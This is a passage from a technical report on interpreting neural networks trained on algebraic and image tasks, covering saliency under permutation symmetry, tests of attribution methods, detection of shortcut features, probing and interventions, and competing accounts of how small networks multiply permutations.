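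For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the procedure returned "crowd noise" and "beep". Bolaños and colleagues count this as a strength, since the procedure could reveal shortcuts they hadn't planned. Of the 30 clips, 21 had labels related to crowds, and the researchers think the "beep" came from music cut into fragments. But they didn't test that classifier on applause without crowd noise, so its reliance on crowds is still a guess.

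### Why shuffled tables give flat maps

In the elliptic-curve data, position 5 always corresponds to the prime 11, but the columns of a shuffled Cayley table have no fixed meaning, so position-by-position saliency is useless there for an invariant network. The derivations and proposed tests below are original, except where a source is named.

Let h be the network's score and P any reordering of rows and columns, with h(Px) = h(x) for every x. Change x by a small amount εd. Then h(Px + εPd) = h(x + εd), so the score responds to a change in a cell of x exactly as it responds to the same change in the place where P puts that cell. In symbols,

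∇h(Px) = P∇h(x).

Shuffling a table shuffles its saliency map in the same way. Suppose the map for a two-by-two table contains the values 6, 0, 2 and 0. Across the table's four arrangements, each of these values appears in every cell once, so the average map has 2 in every cell.

```
6 0        2 2
2 0        2 2
```

The same happens at any size, with or without absolute values. A network that checks associativity and one that relies on an invariant shortcut both give a perfectly flat average. With a limited number of random copies, the average is flat apart from chance variation.

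Undoing each shuffle before averaging doesn't help much for group tables. Replacing each row heading x with xa and each column heading y with a⁻¹y leaves a group table unchanged, and some choice of a moves any given cell to any other cell with the same symbol. Since the table is unchanged, the averaged saliency map must be too, so all cells with the same symbol have equal saliency. The map of a table of size eight has at most eight different values, one for each symbol, and can't pick out a row, a column or a quadrangle.

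All of this assumes that h is invariant for every numerical input, including tables with fractional entries. A network might be invariant only on Latin squares. Take an invariant score for tables of size eight and add

5 × (sum of the first row − 36).

Suppose we add 5 × (sum of the first row − 36) to a network's output. Every row of a Latin square with symbols 1 to 8 adds up to 36, so the extra term is always zero and no answer changes. But the saliency of every cell in the first row rises by 5. High saliency in the first row therefore doesn't prove that the network's answers depend on which row comes first. Shuffling the rows of the test tables and counting changed answers is a more direct check.

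The flat average covers only the cells that shuffling moves. In He and Kim's data on simple groups, the zeros around each table stay in place, so saliency there could still reveal that a network relies on table size.

To learn more, the experimenter has to sort the attributions by relation instead of position. Davies and colleagues did this in their second project, on graphs whose vertices are rearrangements of N items and whose edges are exchanges of two items. The network had to predict the coefficients of a certain polynomial from the graph, without labels on its vertices or edges. For each graph, they kept the vertices whose saliency was in the top 1% for the dataset and counted the kinds of edges between them. Exchanges involving the first or last item were more common among these edges than in the graphs as a whole, and this was still true across ten retrainings. The observation led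 them to a way to split the graph into two parts, and then to a theorem that gives the polynomial from those parts. Davis thinks the network contributed little to the knot result but much more to this one, because the mathematicians had not expected these edges to matter.

For Latin squares, near-misses would be a good place to start. Exchanging two symbols in a two-by-two subsquare of the group table of size eight leaves only one of the seven reorderings that kept the original table unchanged, so the saliency map can vary much more from cell to cell. The experimenter could measure how much of the total absolute saliency falls on the four altered cells, which make up 6.25% of the table. A much larger share would show that the network's score is especially sensitive where associativity breaks, but not that the network checks associativity, since a network that compares the cycles of all pairs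 of rows might react to the same cells.

Alternatively, one can describe each table by invariant quantities, such as the cycle lengths between its rows and the number of two-by-two subsquares, train a second model on those quantities, and compute saliency for it. The result would explain the second model, not the network trained on the tables themselves.

### Tests of the methods themselves

An attribution method can fail by producing maps that hardly depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, did not change at all. With integrated gradients, the signs of the map values stopped matching the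 originals almost immediately, but the maps still looked much like the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized. The second test used networks trained to memorize random labels. Maps from guided backpropagation and integrated gradients still traced the shape of a handwritten digit, so a reader could have mistaken them for reasonable explanations.

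*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weight test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. In a picture of a single object on a plain background, there may be little else for any map to highlight. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

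Finding an unknown shortcut is harder than passing these checks. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built networks with known faults by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They called a network faulty if adding the mark to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to that class, and normal if it switched fewer than 10%. When they knew the mark and tested images containing it, attribution revealed the tag and the stripes but was less effective for the blur. It also falsely highlighted the mark in networks that didn't rely on it. On images without the mark, the attribution maps didn't reliably distinguish faulty networks from normal ones.

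They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge whether a network was fit for use. None of the explanation methods helped without a hint about the shortcut. With a hint, there was evidence that one method helped, but only for visible marks. That method measures how strongly the network responds to a concept the user specifies, so the user must already suspect it. The watermark on the horses may therefore be an unusually favourable case. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Its approach compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut, but an experimenter with one suspect network doesn't have both.

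Training a network to produce better attribution maps may do little to remove a shortcut. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, using pictures of clothes pasted onto photographs. In up to 95% of the training pictures, a coloured patch, the type of background or an overall tint matched the type of clothing. Penalising attribution outside the clothes, or aligning it with their outline, raised the share of attribution on the clothes by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy on pictures with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on additional pictures that showed only the clothes raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, though it had a smaller effect on the maps. The additional pictures helped most with patches and backgrounds, which masking can remove,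 and less with tints, which also cover the clothes.

The maps improved mainly for saliency, which the training targeted, and for closely related methods, and less for occlusion. In one setting with the patch, a combination of these training methods improved accuracy and moved the maps towards the clothes, but the maps became worse at predicting which pixels affected the network's answers. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the training had changed the maps more than the network's behaviour. Someone who judged that network by its maps alone would have underestimated how much it still used the patch.

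## Looking for structure inside the network

An attribution map can't show which calculation a network performs, because very different calculations can depend on the same cells of a table. To find out, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers its hidden neurons produce for a given input.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple model trained to read a property of the input from the activations. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes w·a + b from the activation vector a and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. If the probe does well on held-out inputs, the activations contain the property in a form that is easy to read.

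A network may not use a property that a probe can read from its activations. For example, a network could have two hidden neurons, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the output y = h₁. A probe can read x₂ perfectly from h₂, but the output doesn't depend on it. An experimenter can find this out by intervening, which means changing activations and recording what happens to the output. Setting h₂ to zero changes nothing, while setting h₁ to zero changes the output whenever x₁ isn't zero. If a probe reads a property along a direction u of length 1, the experimenter can replace the activation vector a with a − (a·u)u, which removes the component along u and leaves the rest unchanged.

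### Probing for group properties

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the product of two group elements. They then looked for commutativity, the identity element and subgroups, none of which was marked in the training labels.

To test for commutativity, Kvinge and colleagues measured how often a network gave the same answer to a + b and b + a. A lookup table with every answer correct would also score 100%, so they compared the result with agreement on other pairs of sums that have equal values. As five Transformers learned addition modulo 100, agreement rose sooner for mirrored sums than for the other pairs. The activations for mirrored sums were also more alike. Kvinge and colleagues call each of these tests relatively weak evidence and conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, though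 not a robust one.

The architecture may explain part of the result. A Transformer represents an element the same way on either side of the operation, apart from information about its position, so its representations of a + b and b + a are similar before any training. Repeating the measurement on S₅, where ab and ba usually differ, would show how much of the similarity comes from the architecture.

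The experimenters found no evidence that the networks had learned the role of the identity element e. Accuracy on products with e rose together with accuracy on all the others. When the experimenters left an element g out of training, no network could reliably answer that g·e = g. This second test was probably too hard. Each element was an arbitrary symbol, so training never adjusted the input weights for g, and the network had no way to connect the input g with the output g (own explanation).

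To look for subgroups, the team trained linear probes to tell whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup, such as the even permutations in S₅. As a control, they trained probes on random sets with the same number of elements. The probes generally did much better on the subgroups, especially in later layers. But in some networks that predicted products accurately, the probes performed close to chance. They detected the subgroup of even permutations in transformers that took more than 100 passes through the data to learn S₅, but not in those that learned it within 20 to 50.

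Kvinge and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their results don't show that any network used a subgroup to find its answers. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a property is absent, because the property may be readable at another layer or later in the output. Kvinge (2026), in *PermuFormer*, studied a Transformer trained on 306 permutation tasks. The layer at which a probe could read a property depended on the task and on how the permutation was written, and some answers became readable only after the network had generated part of its output.

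### Two accounts of the same networks

Researchers disagree about how small networks multiply permutations, even though the networks can get every product in S₅ right. These networks have one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a number that depends on the left element a to one that depends on the right element b, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU).

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For addition modulo n, ρ(k) can be the rotation of the plane by the angle 2πk/n. On this account, the network

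1. looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b),
2. multiplies them to get ρ(ab),
3. scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the entries on its diagonal.

For addition, the score is 2cos(2π(a + b − c)/n), which is largest when c = a + b.

Their main network for S₅ relied on two representations. One assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The other, called the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. The traces from these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores.

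An intervention on this network shows why information readable from its activations can be misleading. In the neurons for the standard representation, ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for 77% of the variance in activations, and ρ(ab) for only 11%. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) left the loss unchanged. Removing ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, higher than the 4.79 from giving all 120 elements equal probability.

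In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the one-by-one matrices 1 and −1. They argued that the networks instead use cosets, which are sets obtained by multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element. For example, all the permutations in S₅ that send 1 to 5 form a coset.

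A neuron can test whether the product ab, which applies b first, belongs to the set of permutations that send 1 to 5. If b sends 1 to k, then ab sends 1 to 5 exactly when a sends k to 5. The neuron gives each of the five possible values of k a different number, such as −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. It takes the number for the item that a sends to 5 and subtracts the number for the item that b sends 1 to. The result is zero exactly when the two items match. A ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect those mismatches. Similar neurons for all 25 combinations of a starting item and a destination identify the product by elimination.

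Stander and colleagues tested this account by altering 128 trained networks.

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the left and right inputs' embeddings | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of either side's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The last change even reduced the average loss, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this, because the absolute value does what both neurons do together, but the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

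The output scores can't settle the dispute over whether a network multiplies matrices or counts shared cosets. For the standard representation, the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) equals the number of items that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1, so both methods could rank all 120 answers identically (own calculation).

### Proving accuracy from an account

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The numbers in each neuron come from a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation of S₅, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Such a neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and takes constant values on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

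The structure also explains why networks in the earlier results learned the standard four-dimensional representation of S₅ far more often than the other four-dimensional one. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the other representation needs at least 10² = 100 because its smallest set has ten vectors.

Wu and colleagues then tested each account by trying to use it to prove that a network is accurate. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, and calculates the margin by which its score for the right answer exceeds every other score. It also calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin exceeds that limit, the real network must be right on that input. The share of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

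They applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅, which averaged 100% accuracy when tested on every input. Using their own account, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks. Inspection showed that another 45 didn't fit the account, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neurons, and the accuracy they could guarantee for these was close to zero. Networks with the same design and task can therefore reach a perfect score through different internal mechanisms.

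The proof based on the coset account guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. This doesn't refute the account, because the proof may have set the bound lower than necessary. Stander and colleagues' interventions don't confirm it either, because Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated them on a network that couldn't have been following the coset account. In this dispute, a tight guarantee was better evidence for an account than a successful intervention, though a failed intervention would have counted against an account more than a loose guarantee did.

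Later work supports parts of both accounts. McCracken, Wei and colleagues found exact and approximate coset circuits in networks trained on the symmetries of regular polygons (*The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*). He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised form of training in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They proved that each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (one that doesn't split into smaller ones), together with its complex conjugate. Their theorem assumes that neurons square their inputs and that training uses the complete multiplication table, so it doesn't cover generalisation to held-out products.

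### Right answers from misread digits

Inspection is easier when the designer has given the intermediate values fixed meanings. In a neurosymbolic system, a network turns the input into symbols, and a fixed program computes the answer from them. For example, the network might read two handwritten digits, which the program then multiplies. If training uses only the final answers as labels, the system can learn a reasoning shortcut, where wrong symbols lead to the right answer.

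The task's symmetries determine which wrong symbols can go unnoticed. If the program only checks whether two digits are equal, the network can swap the meanings of the ten digits in any of 10! = 3,628,800 ways without changing an answer. Multiplication is far more restrictive, because misreading one digit changes the product unless the other digit is zero.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained models on arithmetic with handwritten digits, using ten random seeds per task. In 94 of 40,000 evaluations (about 0.2%), the models misread the digits but still gave the right answer. All 94 occurred where the product was zero, and none at the 48 other results that the theory had classed as safe. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, all the shortcuts moved to 7.

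Symmetry accounted for about 70% of the 94. For example, it explains reading 0 × 7 as 0 × 3, because swapping 3 and 7 in the second position leaves the set of pairs with product zero unchanged. It doesn't explain reading 0 × 7 as 0 × 0, which also gives the right answer, because no swap that preserves this set turns 0 × 7 into 0 × 0. Both examples are this report's own.

These networks had not given the digits a consistently wrong set of meanings. Most of the shortcuts could be ordinary misreadings that the zero concealed. A simulation with independent errors at each network's own error rates produced 6.2 shortcuts per seed, compared with 9.4 observed. The observed number was higher for all ten seeds, so independent misreadings don't explain all of the shortcuts.

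### Which layers carry a shortcut

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much different layers contribute to a known shortcut in image networks. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit matched the photograph's class in at least 127 of every 128 training pictures. Training on these pictures raised the error of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, from 4.3% to 25.3% on test pictures with random digits.

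They divided each network into six blocks and trained some on clean pictures and the rest on pictures with the shortcut. Two measurements describe the early blocks:

- *Encoding* of the spurious feature is the share of the added error that disappears when the early blocks train on clean pictures and the later ones on pictures with the shortcut.
- *Forgetting* of the core feature is the share that remains when the early blocks train on pictures with the shortcut and the later ones on clean pictures.

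The table shows how much each block adds to these shares in ResNet-18. The second dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of faces, and the shortcut is a correlation between hair colour and gender. (Slightly negative values are within about two standard errors of zero.)

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, digit in the corner | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
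| Encoding, gender | 0.7% | −3.2% | 9.2% | 23.0% | 64.5% | 6.2% |
| Forgetting, digit in the corner | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |
| Forgetting, gender | −0.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 80.2% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcuts are spread throughout the network, with shallow layers mainly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mainly forgetting the core feature. The order fits the table, but "shallow" is a loose description because the first block contributes almost nothing and most of the encoding of gender happens in the fifth.

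The word "forgetting" also needs care. The sixth block is only the final linear layer, which turns the features into class scores. Training that layer on clean pictures, while the other five blocks trained on pictures with the digit shortcut, removed 76% of the added error and left a total error of about 9.4% (own calculation). The earlier blocks must therefore have kept most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but the final layer had not used it well.

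This method requires a clean version of the training data, so it can only locate a shortcut that is already known. The dataset and architecture explained more than 80% of the variation in where networks encoded the spurious feature, so finding it in the fourth block of one network is weak evidence of where it will be in another.
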